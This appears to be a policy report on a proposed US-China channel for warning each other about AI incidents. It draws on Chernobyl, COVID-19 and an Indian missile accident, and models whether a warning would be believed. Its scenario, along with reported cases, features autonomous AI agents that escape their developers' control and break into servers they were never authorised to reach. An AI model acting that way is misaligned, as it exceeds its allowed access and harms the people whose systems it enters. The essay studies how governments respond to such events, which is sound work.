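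It is hard to tell whether the meetings make the sea and air safer. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The MMCA was not meeting for almost all of those two years. But American officials reported fewer such intercepts after the Woodside summit, before the delegations had met again. The intercepts and the meetings probably both depended on what the leaders wanted, and the talks had a smaller effect.

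Godek and Elmgren's dialogue would also be broader than the MMCA. It would include domestic AI rules and the views of industry representatives, whereas the MMCA deals with operational questions such as how close two ships may pass. Each added subject gives the governments something else to disagree about, as they did over the agenda in 2020. A first version could leave out domestic rules and cover only definitions, procedures and reviews.

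The dialogue and the warning line should be separate enough that either can continue without the other. Elmgren and Koh suggest placing notification "within or alongside" the intergovernmental AI dialogue. After 2022, "alongside" looks much safer. The governments could agree in writing that cancelling or postponing a meeting never affects the line, and that duty officers will keep acknowledging messages in the meantime. A government determined to show its anger could still break the promise, but it would have to do so openly, whereas in 2022 Beijing could leave the defence link unused without formally ending it.

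### The memorandum of 2026 and the chip rule

Military links were improving before the September summit. In July Alvaro Smith, a Pentagon official responsible for China, said the two armed forces were "actively repairing a once broken military-to-military channel", according to Robson (2026) in Stars and Stripes. In September the governments said their militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", Xinhua reported.

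As of early December, there is no public record that the memorandum has been signed. The working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, with Cynthia Carras leading for the Pentagon and Senior Colonel Wang Wei for China. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that they discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. This American account calls the meeting annual, but the group has missed some years. It dates from 2020, and China's Defence Ministry counted the November meeting as the fourth, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Neither account mentions a signed memorandum.

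On 15 November the Russian magazine Profile relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing negotiations over the memorandum, and that the two sides hoped to finish before the Shenzhen summit. They do not seem to have done so. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a hug at the airport and talk of farm exports, but no signing. Until the memorandum exists, a warning about a malfunctioning military drone would have to go over the Defense Telephone Link under the 2015 rules, which allow up to a day for a reply.

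The US Commerce Department's rule of 16 November on chips and rented computing further strained relations. It requires licences for certain chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry called it economic coercion that went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

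The MMCA delegations met in Shanghai two days after the rule came out. This is good evidence that narrow military meetings can continue during a technology dispute, at least while both presidents want good relations. It is weaker evidence that an AI dialogue would continue, because naval officers do not negotiate over chips. China's Commerce Ministry, which has spoken for the AI dialogue, threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). If the ministry wanted to show its displeasure, postponing an AI session would sacrifice little and would fit the subject of the dispute.

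In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and China responded by suspending its part in a joint working group on cybersecurity. The two governments therefore lost their main forum for discussing hacking while they were in a dispute over it. They agreed on a point of contact for cybercrime 16 months later.

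## Why a government might not report an incident

Once the company has told Washington that its agent is loose in Chinese servers, US officials must decide whether to tell Beijing. The September texts do not oblige either government to send a warning, so staying silent would break no agreement. Officials would also be tempted to stay silent because they might never face any trouble if they did, whereas reporting the incident would cause trouble the same day.

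### What each choice costs

A report can reveal what a country's models can do. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face break-in disclosed that one of the two models behind it was a powerful unreleased model. The US government might not want to tell China what such a model can break into. It would also be admitting that the developer could not contain the model, which would interest anyone hoping to steal it.

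Protecting intelligence sources is a harder problem. Washington might learn about the runaway agent because the National Security Agency is already inside the port's network and sees the agent arrive. A prompt and precise warning would then reveal to China that someone had been watching the network. American officials could ask the company to check its records and then report only what it found, but that would take time, and the company might find nothing.

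The Chinese hospital might demand compensation, reporters would ask the president how this could happen, and the company might lose customers. The company also has to consider how its own government might react. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered it to restrict foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5. A developer that has seen how quickly the government can issue such an order has a reason to keep an incident to itself.

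If the American government stays silent about an accidental intrusion, defenders in Beijing have to work out the cause themselves and may decide it was an attack. If they later learn the truth, the American government will have to answer for both the accident and the concealment, and its next denial will be less credible. It also may not control when the truth comes out. For example, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

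### When reporting pays

Reporting pays when it costs less than the expected cost of keeping quiet:

*R* < *pF* + *M*

- *R* is the cost of reporting, minus the value of any help the report brings.
- *p* is the chance, between 0 and 1, that the other government finds out the truth anyway.
- *F* is the cost to the silent government if that happens, including the blame for hiding the accident.
- *M* is the expected cost of a misreading, meaning the chance that the other government takes the unexplained damage for an attack, multiplied by the harm its response would do.

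In an invented example, reporting an incident does a government 10 units of harm (*R*). Staying silent does it 2 units (*M*) whether or not it is found out, and another 40 (*F*) if it is. If the chance of being found out is 5 per cent, the expected harm from silence is 0.05 × 40 + 2 = 4, and a calculating government says nothing. If the chance is 50 per cent, the expected harm is 22, and it reports. The break-even chance is (*R* − *M*)/*F*, which here is 20 per cent. When *M* is larger than *R*, reporting is the better choice even if nobody would ever discover the truth. A government whose AI agent has hit a Chinese port during a standoff over Taiwan is probably in that position.

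This assumes that a government calculates as one person would, which no government does. Current officials bear most of *R*, while *F* may fall on their successors. *R* also grows with time, because a government that reports on the tenth day admits to nine days of silence as well as the accident. An official who has already waited therefore has more reason to keep waiting.

### Chernobyl

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, no general treaty required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had only voluntary guidelines.

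At first the leaders in Moscow did not know how bad the Chernobyl accident was. The first official report to the Politburo said that the fire was out, the core was being cooled and nobody needed to leave the city, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019). By Sunday they knew the accident was worse than reported and were evacuating Pripyat, but they still told no other country.

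On Monday morning, workers arriving at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant set off its radiation alarms. The wind was coming from the Soviet Union, so a Swedish diplomat in Moscow telephoned three Soviet agencies. Schmemann's *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant* reported that day that all three said they had no explanation. Some of the people who answered may have been telling the truth. KGB chairman Viktor Chebrikov told the Politburo the same day that "only a small circle of people know about the accident".

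The minutes of that meeting, the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986*, show the leaders agreeing quickly to make an announcement. Mikhail Gorbachev said they must not delay. Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the explosion and the radioactive cloud anyway. That meant *p* was now close to 1. At nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion, a television newsreader read a statement of four short sentences. It gave no information about when the accident had happened, how much radiation had escaped or where the cloud was going.

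Admitting the accident let Soviet officials immediately seek foreign help. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Thousands Flee Soviet Disaster*, they asked Sweden how to put out a reactor fire, and a Swedish inspector suggested asking Britain, which had fought a graphite fire at Windscale in 1957.

The Soviet government also had some reason to fear that the US would use the information against it. In a memo, Jack Matlock of the US National Security Council staff called the Soviet handling of the accident a "PR fiasco". He advised against exploiting it too much, but added that "there are ways we can capitalize on this indirectly". Since much of the fiasco was the secrecy, an earlier announcement would have left the US less to exploit.

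The Soviet Union's eventual report on Chernobyl was detailed but incomplete. According to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), the Politburo knew by July that both the reactor's design and its staff were at fault. At an IAEA meeting in Vienna the following month, the Soviet delegation impressed foreign experts with its openness but mainly blamed the operators. The country was still running more than a dozen reactors of the same type. An AI developer could likewise promptly report what its agent had done but leave out that every copy of the model had the same fault.

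### The 1986 convention

Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986). If an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could affect safety in another country, the state where it happened must "forthwith" notify the countries at risk and the IAEA. It must give the nature, time and place of the accident, then promptly supply whatever else it knows, including the "assumed or established cause". Each state must also keep a contact point available at all times and, as far as reasonably practicable, promptly answer affected countries' questions.

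Several terms of the Early Notification Convention reduce the drawbacks of reporting a nuclear accident. The sender can provide details in confidence, and a first message need only contain the information available at the time. No article of the convention covers compensation. States can opt out of having disputes settled by arbitration or the International Court of Justice, as the United States and China both did when they joined. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* counts 136 parties, including a few international organisations.

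The convention does not penalise states for failing to report, however, and this mattered in 2017. That autumn, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and weather models traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak plant. The IAEA asked 43 countries about it, and none reported an event that could explain the release. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, denied any incident. An international commission investigated, but ENSREG, the European nuclear regulators' group, regretted that no joint conclusion was possible.

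No country had accepted responsibility for the 2017 release of radioactive ruthenium by 2020, when Hopp, Zok and colleagues published *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*. They compared ruthenium from an air filter in Vienna with the kinds found in spent fuel, and concluded that it had most likely escaped from Russia's Mayak nuclear site during the reprocessing of ordinary power-station fuel.

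Russia could have argued that the convention did not apply, because the levels in Europe were too low to endanger anyone. But although other countries could detect the release, nobody could prove where it came from, and Russia faced few consequences for its denials. In the inequality, *p* has to mean the chance that the other side can establish the truth, not just notice the damage. AI incidents are probably more like the ruthenium release than Chernobyl in this respect, because victims can often detect an intrusion but not trace it.

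Russia's silence about the ruthenium still left it open to suspicion, because outsiders could not rule out a military source until Hopp and colleagues published their results. If the release came from civilian fuel, as the evidence suggests, a less embarrassing accident looked like a possible weapons accident for almost three years.

### COVID-19 and the 24-hour rule

Under the International Health Regulations, a government that judges, using the Annex 2 questions, that an outbreak may be of international concern has 24 hours to notify the WHO. If the WHO hears of an outbreak from someone else and asks the government about it, the government has 24 hours to send at least an initial reply.

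In late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan told local health officials about a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. The city's health commission sent hospitals internal notices on 30 December, and somebody leaked them online. The next day the commission published a short statement about 27 cases, which the WHO's office in China found on the commission's website. The WHO asked for more information on 1 January and received details of 44 cases on 3 January.

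The delays over the following two weeks were more serious than the day-late reply, which would not have mattered much by itself. Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus's genome in the first days of January, but the National Health Commission had told them not to publish without permission. A team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai published a sequence anyway on 11 January, and the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day for "rectification". Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

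Some of this delay came from honest uncertainty about a new disease. But Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, told state television that a local government could release such information only once authorised. The city reported no new cases for several days in mid-January, while Hubei province held its annual political meetings.

Local officials delayed reporting the outbreak because their superiors could punish them for causing alarm, while the harm from the delay fell on the country and then on everybody else. The inequality would predict prompt reporting, since an epidemic can't stay hidden for long. It fails here because the officials only had to avoid being the person who announced it that week.

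Countries that report quickly can suffer for it. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of Covid, and their government told the WHO within days. Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five nearby countries the following day, and many other governments imposed similar restrictions. South Africa's government complained that they were punishing it for being good at detecting variants. The International Health Regulations discourage unnecessary travel restrictions, but the WHO cannot stop them. If China responded to the first honest American notice by blocking American cloud services, the United States might not send another.

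### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and their armies had a hotline that officers used regularly.

India's agreements with Pakistan did not clearly cover the accidental missile launch. A 2005 agreement requires notice of ballistic missile tests, but the BrahMos is a cruise missile and its launch was not a test. A 2007 agreement requires immediate notice of certain accidents with nuclear weapons, but this missile was not carrying one. A 1991 agreement requires each side to investigate accidental violations of the other's airspace and report the results without delay, but it was written with aircraft in mind.

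Pakistan's military announced the intrusion on 10 March and described the missile's path. India gave its first public explanation on the evening of 11 March, two days after the launch. Its Defence Ministry said a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused an accidental firing, and called the incident deeply regrettable. Pakistan's Foreign Ministry asked why India had not told it immediately. There is no public evidence that India used the hotline before the Pakistani military's announcement.

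India has not explained the delay. Officers may have needed a day to establish what had happened, and they probably also needed their leaders' approval to admit it to Pakistan. India was also selling the missile abroad. Six weeks earlier, the Philippines had become the first foreign buyer, in a deal worth about $375 million, though no public evidence connects the sale to the delay.

Pakistani radar had tracked the missile, so India could not hide it, and mistaking it for an attack could have been catastrophic. Bloomberg later reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something seemed amiss. On any reasonable estimate of the risks, India should have called within minutes. A government that knows it will have to admit an accident may still want a day or two to choose its words, and the other side may retaliate in that time. This is a strong reason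 to let duty officers send a first message, such as "this launch was not ordered", before anyone has settled on an explanation.

### Making a report cheaper

Most of the proposed remedies are meant to reduce *R*. In the earlier example, cutting *R* from 10 to 4 would lower the break-even chance of discovery from 20 per cent to 5 per cent.

Elmgren and Koh would make notices voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. Kyle Chan would also postpone any negotiation over what each side must disclose, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). This makes the channel easier to agree on, but also makes it easier for a government to stay silent. Under a binding rule, a government that hid an accident would also have broken its word, which raises *F*. But neither Russia in 2017 nor Wuhan in 2020 reported promptly, despite binding rules.

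A compromise would leave the first notice voluntary but require governments to answer a direct question within a few hours, even if only to say "we are checking". The 1986 convention and the health regulations both require answers, and China first gave the WHO details about COVID-19 after the WHO had asked. Such a duty would have made the three Soviet agencies ask their superiors about Chernobyl.

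The notice could state that it admits no legal fault. The two governments did something similar in 1999, when the United States paid $4.5 million to the families of those killed and to those injured in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and described the payment as voluntary and not an acknowledgement of legal liability. A notice about a private company's agent is also less legally damaging than it sounds, because a state is not generally responsible for what a private company does without its instructions. But a state can be responsible for knowingly letting its territory be used to harm another state, and a notice would prove when it knew. A no-fault clause between the two governments would not stop the hospital from suing the company in a California court.

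Confidentiality needs more care, since a secret warning is useless to the engineers at the port. The two governments could share addresses and file names with anyone defending a network, but limit the company's name and the suspected cause to a few officials. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, an undated brief, recommends that reports be confidential and non-punitive, but also that a joint working group of developers from both countries review them. That would show a company's worst failures to its competitors. Government engineers would be safer reviewers, at least until the details no longer mattered commercially.

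American aviation has a well-tested limit on using a report against the person who sent it. Pilots who make a mistake can report it to NASA, the space agency, which removes their names before analysing the reports. The aviation regulator may not use those reports to punish them, except for accidents and crimes. The system works partly because NASA has no power to punish pilots and no interest in it. The US and China have no equivalent, because the government that receives a notice is also the one that might impose sanctions. They could still promise not to use a notice, or anything learned only from it, as grounds for sanctions, export controls or prosecution, but nothing announced so far includes such a promise.

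Both sides say they want reciprocity. Bessent spoke in New York of a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", ChinaTechNews.com reported. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai listed reciprocity first among the principles for AI cooperation and included safety-incident reporting in it, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter's survey of Chinese views. Reciprocity in how each side treats the other's notices would help a great deal, but requiring each side to send the same number would do harm. If an American official held back a warning because the United States had sent five that year and China only two, the hospital that needed the warning would suffer.

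Each government can also raise *p*, the chance that an unreported incident is discovered, without the other's permission. In 1986, radiation alarms in Sweden forced the Soviet Union to announce the Chernobyl accident sooner than any treaty would have. Better monitoring at hospitals and ports, and records kept for years, would give both governments less reason to hope that an accident would go unnoticed.

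### American objections

Many Americans would expect China to collect American warnings and send few of its own. Companies' behaviour offers some evidence for this. AI Imperative 2030's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty AI companies and found that 60 per cent of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on novel risks involving their products. Publishing is different from reporting privately to a government, and Chinese companies must report many cyber incidents to their regulators. But the finding suggests that a Chinese accident would be less likely to become public, so Beijing would have less reason to report it.

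The best reply to the concern that China might not reciprocate is that an American warning protects Americans either way. If Beijing is deciding whether to retaliate for something an American company's AI agent did, Washington benefits from explaining it right away. If China doesn't report its own accidents, the United States loses only information that it doesn't receive now. The argument is weaker for incidents that could not be mistaken for attacks, and Washington could reasonably withhold reports of those until China reciprocates.

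Elmgren and Koh address another American worry, that China will ask for concessions in exchange for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. In July 2024, for example, Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. They reply that neither side can easily use the channel as leverage if both fear the same accidents, and they see signs that the two governments' views of the risk are converging, though that may not last. A firmer safeguard is that the channel is voluntary and takes little to run, so Washington can refuse concessions and send its warnings through the embassy if Beijing withdraws. MacCarthy and Schonander similarly advise against giving China better chips in return for restricting its open models.

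### Chinese objections

A Chinese official would worry that a report about a Chinese company's failure could become evidence for sanctions or export controls. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, put the Chinese AI developer Zhipu on its trade blacklist, saying the company was helping to modernise China's military. If a Zhipu agent broke into American servers and Beijing admitted it, US officials could easily cite the admission as a reason to keep the company on the list.

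Some Americans have described the talks in terms that would confirm this suspicion. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July that dialogue gave the United States a view of China's successes and failures in AI. Without it, she asked, how could Americans understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*)? Chu was arguing for more dialogue in general, but a Chinese security official could quote her remark as a reason to report nothing.

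A written limit on how the United States could use a notice would help, but no American administration could promise to ignore an attack on a hospital by a company's agent, and the promise would not bind Congress. A better reassurance is that the notice need not contain much that the Americans could use. The hospital in Ohio would already have its own records of the intrusion, and a first message could leave out the company's name. If American investigators traced the agent to Zhipu without any word from Beijing, the case for sanctions would be stronger because it would include the concealment.

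Cai objected more broadly that China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone, and that AI security should not become an excuse for restricting open-source models. MacCarthy and Schonander likewise expect China to see pressure on its open models as a disguised attempt to hold back its AI industry. The two governments can avoid most of these objections by writing the notification form together and limiting it to what happened, leaving out whether the developer should have released the model. If a gang uses an open Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Beijing could then pass on what its engineers know about recognising the model's activity without conceding that releasing the model was a mistake.

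## Whether a warning would be believed and what would follow

Suppose Washington tells Beijing, despite the drawbacks of reporting, that an American company's AI agent is out of control on Chinese servers. Chinese leaders then have to decide whether to believe it, because the United States could send the same message after attacking the port on purpose, to delay retaliation by a few hours.

### Cheap talk

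Economists call a message *cheap talk* when sending it requires no sacrifice, it doesn't bind the sender and the receiver can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, sets out the standard model, in which one party knows the facts and sends a message to another, who has to act. How much the message can convey depends on how closely their goals match. The sender can simply tell the truth if both want exactly the same outcome, but the receiver does best to ignore the message if their goals are very different.

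Most cases lie in between. Suppose an incident's seriousness is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the receiver wants to respond in proportion. The sender wants a response 0.1 milder than the incident warrants. If the receiver believed exact figures, the sender would understate each one by 0.1. The receiver would learn to add the 0.1 back, the sender would understate by more, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. But the sender can still credibly choose between two words, "minor" for anything below 0.7 and "serious" for anything above it.

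The line between "minor" and "serious" falls at 0.7 because a sender at that severity has no reason to prefer either word. The receiver responds to "minor" at 0.35 and to "serious" at 0.85, the midpoints of the two ranges, and the sender wants 0.6, which is halfway between them. With a bias of *b*, the line is at ½ + 2*b*, so once *b* reaches 0.25, even a choice between two words conveys nothing about severity. This is a reason to put a few broad grades of severity on the notification form rather than a score out of a hundred.

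It is harder to establish through a message that the event was an accident, because a covert attacker would also want the receiver to believe that. A warning is still some evidence of an accident, since not every attacker would want to send one. A spy wants the victim to notice nothing, and a warning would reveal the intrusion. A government that damages a port to force a concession wants its rival to know who did it. Falsely claiming an accident is useful mainly to a government that wants to do damage and escape the blame, and such governments have usually managed without sending a message. The Stuxnet program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings, so that the failures looked like faulty machinery. NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and which Washington and London blamed on Russian military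 intelligence, looked like the work of criminals demanding ransom.

An attacker who sent a warning about a company's agent as cover would also lose some deniability. Before the warning, Chinese investigators may have only a list of network addresses. The warning would confirm that the intruder was American.

### How far a warning should change the estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much this matters. All the figures here are invented for illustration. Before any message, Chinese officials put the chance of a deliberate attack at 40 per cent. They think that a government that had an accident would send a warning 80 per cent of the time, and that an attacker would fake one 20 per cent of the time. Then:

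*P*(attack, given a warning) = (0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.56 ≈ 14%

Out of 100 such incidents, 40 would be attacks, producing 8 false warnings, and 60 would be accidents, producing 48 true ones. Of the 56 warnings, 8 would be false, or about 14 per cent. The other 44 incidents would bring no warning, and 32 of those would be attacks, so silence would raise the estimated probability of an attack from 40 to about 73 per cent.

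| Honest governments warn | Attackers fake a warning | Chance of attack after a warning | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 73% |
| 80% | 60% | 33% | 57% |
| 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| 10% | 20% | 57% | 37% |

In the second row, attackers lie more often, and a warning lowers the estimate only to one third. In the third row, they lie as often as honest governments tell the truth, so a warning does not change the estimate.

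The first row implies that the more the two governments trust the channel, the more alarming a missing message becomes. If Washington were innocent but hadn't yet heard about the agent, it would look guiltier with a trusted channel than with none. This could easily happen, since OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the Medicare break-in. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that the nuclear risk reduction centres never had this problem, because they carry states' notices about their own actions, not those of private companies.

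The last row covers the case where companies are so slow that only one honest government in ten can send a warning on the first night. A warning should then make Beijing think an attack is more likely, because an attacker always knows about the attack, while an innocent government usually doesn't know about the accident. Silence is weak evidence either way. Better monitoring at the developers would therefore make American warnings more believable as well as quicker. Until that monitoring exists, Beijing would be wise to ask Washington about an incident before drawing conclusions from its silence.

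Officials' initial estimate of the chance that an incident is an attack matters as much as the channel. If the two navies were facing each other off Taiwan, Chinese officials might start at 80 per cent, and the trusted warning in the first row would lower their estimate only to 50 per cent.

### What an attacker could not easily fake

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis separated signals, which a government can send whether or not they are true, from indices, which observers trust because they think the government couldn't easily manipulate them. The sender of a warning can add some indices, but doing so has drawbacks. The table uses the case of the American agent in Chinese networks.

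| Evidence | How Chinese defenders could check it | What an attacker would lose by providing it | What it reveals about the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical signs | Search their own logs for the addresses and files | Every foothold on the list | How closely the company tracks its models |
| Visible shutdown | Watch the company's traffic stop at a stated minute | The attack, if the shutdown is permanent | How much control the company still has |
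| Help in stopping the agent | Try the method on one isolated server | The copies already inside China | How the agent works, and its weak points |
| A record of true reports | Compare old notices with their own findings | Belief in its future warnings | A history of its companies' failures |

An attacker could also list addresses that match the port's logs, so the defenders need to check whether the list is complete. A government that falsely claimed an accident as cover would disclose the easily detected intrusions at the hospital and conceal the harder-to-detect one at a shipyard. The defenders should therefore search hardest for intrusions the sender left out.

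Suppose, again with invented figures, that an honest company's list covers everything the defenders find 70 per cent of the time, and a deceiver's list only 10 per cent of the time. In the table's second row, where attackers often lie, the chance of an attack is 33 per cent. A complete list would lower that to about 7 per cent, and an incomplete one would raise it to 60 per cent. Honest companies do miss things, and OpenAI's first account to Australia was wrong about the credentials, so the defenders should ask about a gap in the list before making an accusation.

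A shutdown has a different weakness, which is that it's poor evidence about who gave the orders. If the company stops the agent the moment Beijing asks, a suspicious official could conclude that the Americans had controlled it all along, since a company that had truly lost control might be unable to stop the copies running on Chinese servers. The shutdown still ends the harm and shows goodwill. Early disclosure is better evidence, because an attacker loses a great deal by sending the full list of servers in the first hour and almost nothing by sending it after the port has stopped working.

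The company's records are the best evidence of what happened, but also the evidence it would least like to show. It could keep them private at first and still make later changes detectable by sending a hash of the complete log with its first message. If the two governments agreed weeks later to show a Chinese investigator the log, the investigator could recompute the hash and detect any edits made since. With a slightly more elaborate version, called a Merkle tree, the company could reveal selected entries and prove that they belonged to the original log without revealing the rest. Neither method proves that the log was true when the company hashed it, but a company that wanted to deceive would need to have the complete false log ready when it sent the first message.

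Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* argues that verification is difficult in AI because inspectors can count missiles but can hardly count algorithms or work out everything an algorithm can do. This is a serious obstacle to an arms control treaty. It is less of an obstacle to checking a warning about an incident, because the defenders only need to check an account of a single event, and half of the evidence is on their own machines.

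The AI developer's employees are another safeguard against a false warning. To pass off a military operation as a runaway commercial agent, the US government would need the developer's help or silence, and many employees would know that no agent had escaped. American AI companies have not been good at keeping their staff quiet. Employees of a Chinese company would run much greater risks by speaking up, so this safeguard gives Beijing more reason to believe Washington than it gives Washington to believe Beijing.

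### The October 2016 message and other evidence

On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the Obama administration sent Moscow a message over the cyber link between the two nuclear centres. Greg Miller, Ellen Nakashima and Adam Entous reported this in the *Washington Post* the following June. The Americans wrote that they had detected malicious activity from servers in Russia aimed at US election systems, and that they would regard meddling as unacceptable interference. Russia confirmed receipt the next day but responded to the accusation only after the election, with a denial.

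The link itself worked, and an acknowledgement came within a day. The warning's effect on Russian behaviour is unclear. American officials saw no tampering with the vote count on election day, but nobody knows whether Moscow had planned any. A US indictment from July 2018 alleges that in November, shortly before the vote, Russian military intelligence officers sent more than 100 malicious emails to people running elections in Florida. If so, they continued after the warning. On 29 December Obama imposed sanctions and expelled 35 Russian officials.

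Moscow's denial was no evidence of its innocence, because Russia would have issued it whether or not it was guilty. By contrast, a government that reports an accident admits, against its own interest, that the intruder came from its territory.

Governments have also lied over such links. In late December 1979 President Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, though Soviet forces had just killed its leader, Hafizullah Amin. A few days later Carter said on television that Brezhnev's account was false and that the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet aims more than anything before it.

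The person delivering a lie may not know it is one, as the State Department's spokesman apparently didn't in the U-2 affair. Before the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy often met Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer working in Washington under cover as a journalist. Bolshakov passed on Khrushchev's assurance that the weapons going to Cuba were purely defensive, apparently without knowing about the nuclear missiles. Once the Kennedys found out about the missiles, they stopped relying on him.

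True warnings can also be disbelieved. In October 1950, Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador in Beijing, K. M. Panikkar, that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. Officials in Washington thought Panikkar was too friendly to Beijing and took the message for a bluff. Hundreds of thousands of Chinese soldiers were soon fighting the Americans. An article in War on the Rocks, an American journal on security, faults Washington for never asking Beijing directly whether it should take the indirect warnings seriously. A direct line would have removed the doubts about Panikkar, but Washington might still have doubted Zhou.

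*The Price of Peace* (2020), by Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun, describes two survey experiments on Americans' reactions to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. When Iran signalled goodwill at some sacrifice to itself, the people who most readily updated their beliefs were those who had needed the least reassurance to begin with, so the signal pushed opinions further apart. The experiments surveyed members of the public rather than senior officials, but the finding suggests that a warning might convince the officials in Beijing who already doubted that the incident was an attack and leave their more hawkish colleagues unmoved.

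Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon take a more favorable view of hotlines in *Trusting through the Moscow–Washington Hotline* (2020). They argue that the line steadied Cold War crises partly because leaders who used it took on the role of partners in preventing a war. This is hard to distinguish from the opposite explanation, that leaders used the line when they already wanted to calm things down, because, as Ruhl remarks, nobody can rerun history without the hotline.

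In 2020, Milley reassured Li with little more than his word, and China did not attack. But we don't know how much Li believed him, or whether China would have done anything if Milley hadn't called.

### From receipt to review

A duty officer in Beijing who receives the warning should acknowledge it immediately without saying whether it is true, for example with "received and being checked". The officer would need permission to send an acknowledgement that implied the warning was accepted as true. At a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations*, David Helvey, a former Pentagon official for the Indo-Pacific, said that hotlines perform differently in a real crisis from how their designers intended, and that much depends on whether leaders have delegated authority beforehand and built some trust.

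The officer next verifies the signature while engineers compare the message with their logs. Elmgren and Koh observe that the existing US-China links lack specialists who could both describe an AI incident and judge its significance. A general on the defence link would not know whether an agent copying itself to thirty servers is normal behaviour for a faulty model or a sign of careful planning.

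The receiver's own checks can go wrong too, particularly if officials use AI for them. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, relays a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report that spring. The model's output wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry more generally that AI will overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis and speed up escalation. Engineers who search a log for forty addresses don't need a language model to interpret the results, and the two governments could agree not to use one in the first assessment.

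While the engineers check, leaders have to decide which responses to delay. Most of what defenders want to do on the first night takes place inside their own networks, such as blocking addresses, isolating servers and switching the port to manual operation. They should do all of this whether the warning is true or false. They need to believe the warning only when they consider acting abroad, for example by disabling the company's machines, so Beijing would have to trust the message only enough to delay retaliation until the morning.

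International law points roughly the same way. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, an injured state should normally call on the other state to stop, and notify it, before taking countermeasures (acts that would be unlawful if they were not a response to a wrong), though it may take urgent measures to protect its rights. If it blames the wrong state, it is responsible for the mistake. China has been wary of applying countermeasures to cyberspace, so an American lawyer could not count on this argument, but Chinese officials who wanted a reason to wait could use it.

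Waiting is harder if the agent has reached a military system. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, reported for Reuters that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to judge the other's role. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, which may include cyberattacks. If a warning concerned a military system, the receiver could not wait for a log search, and the first message would have to go to the military command and the engineers at the same time.

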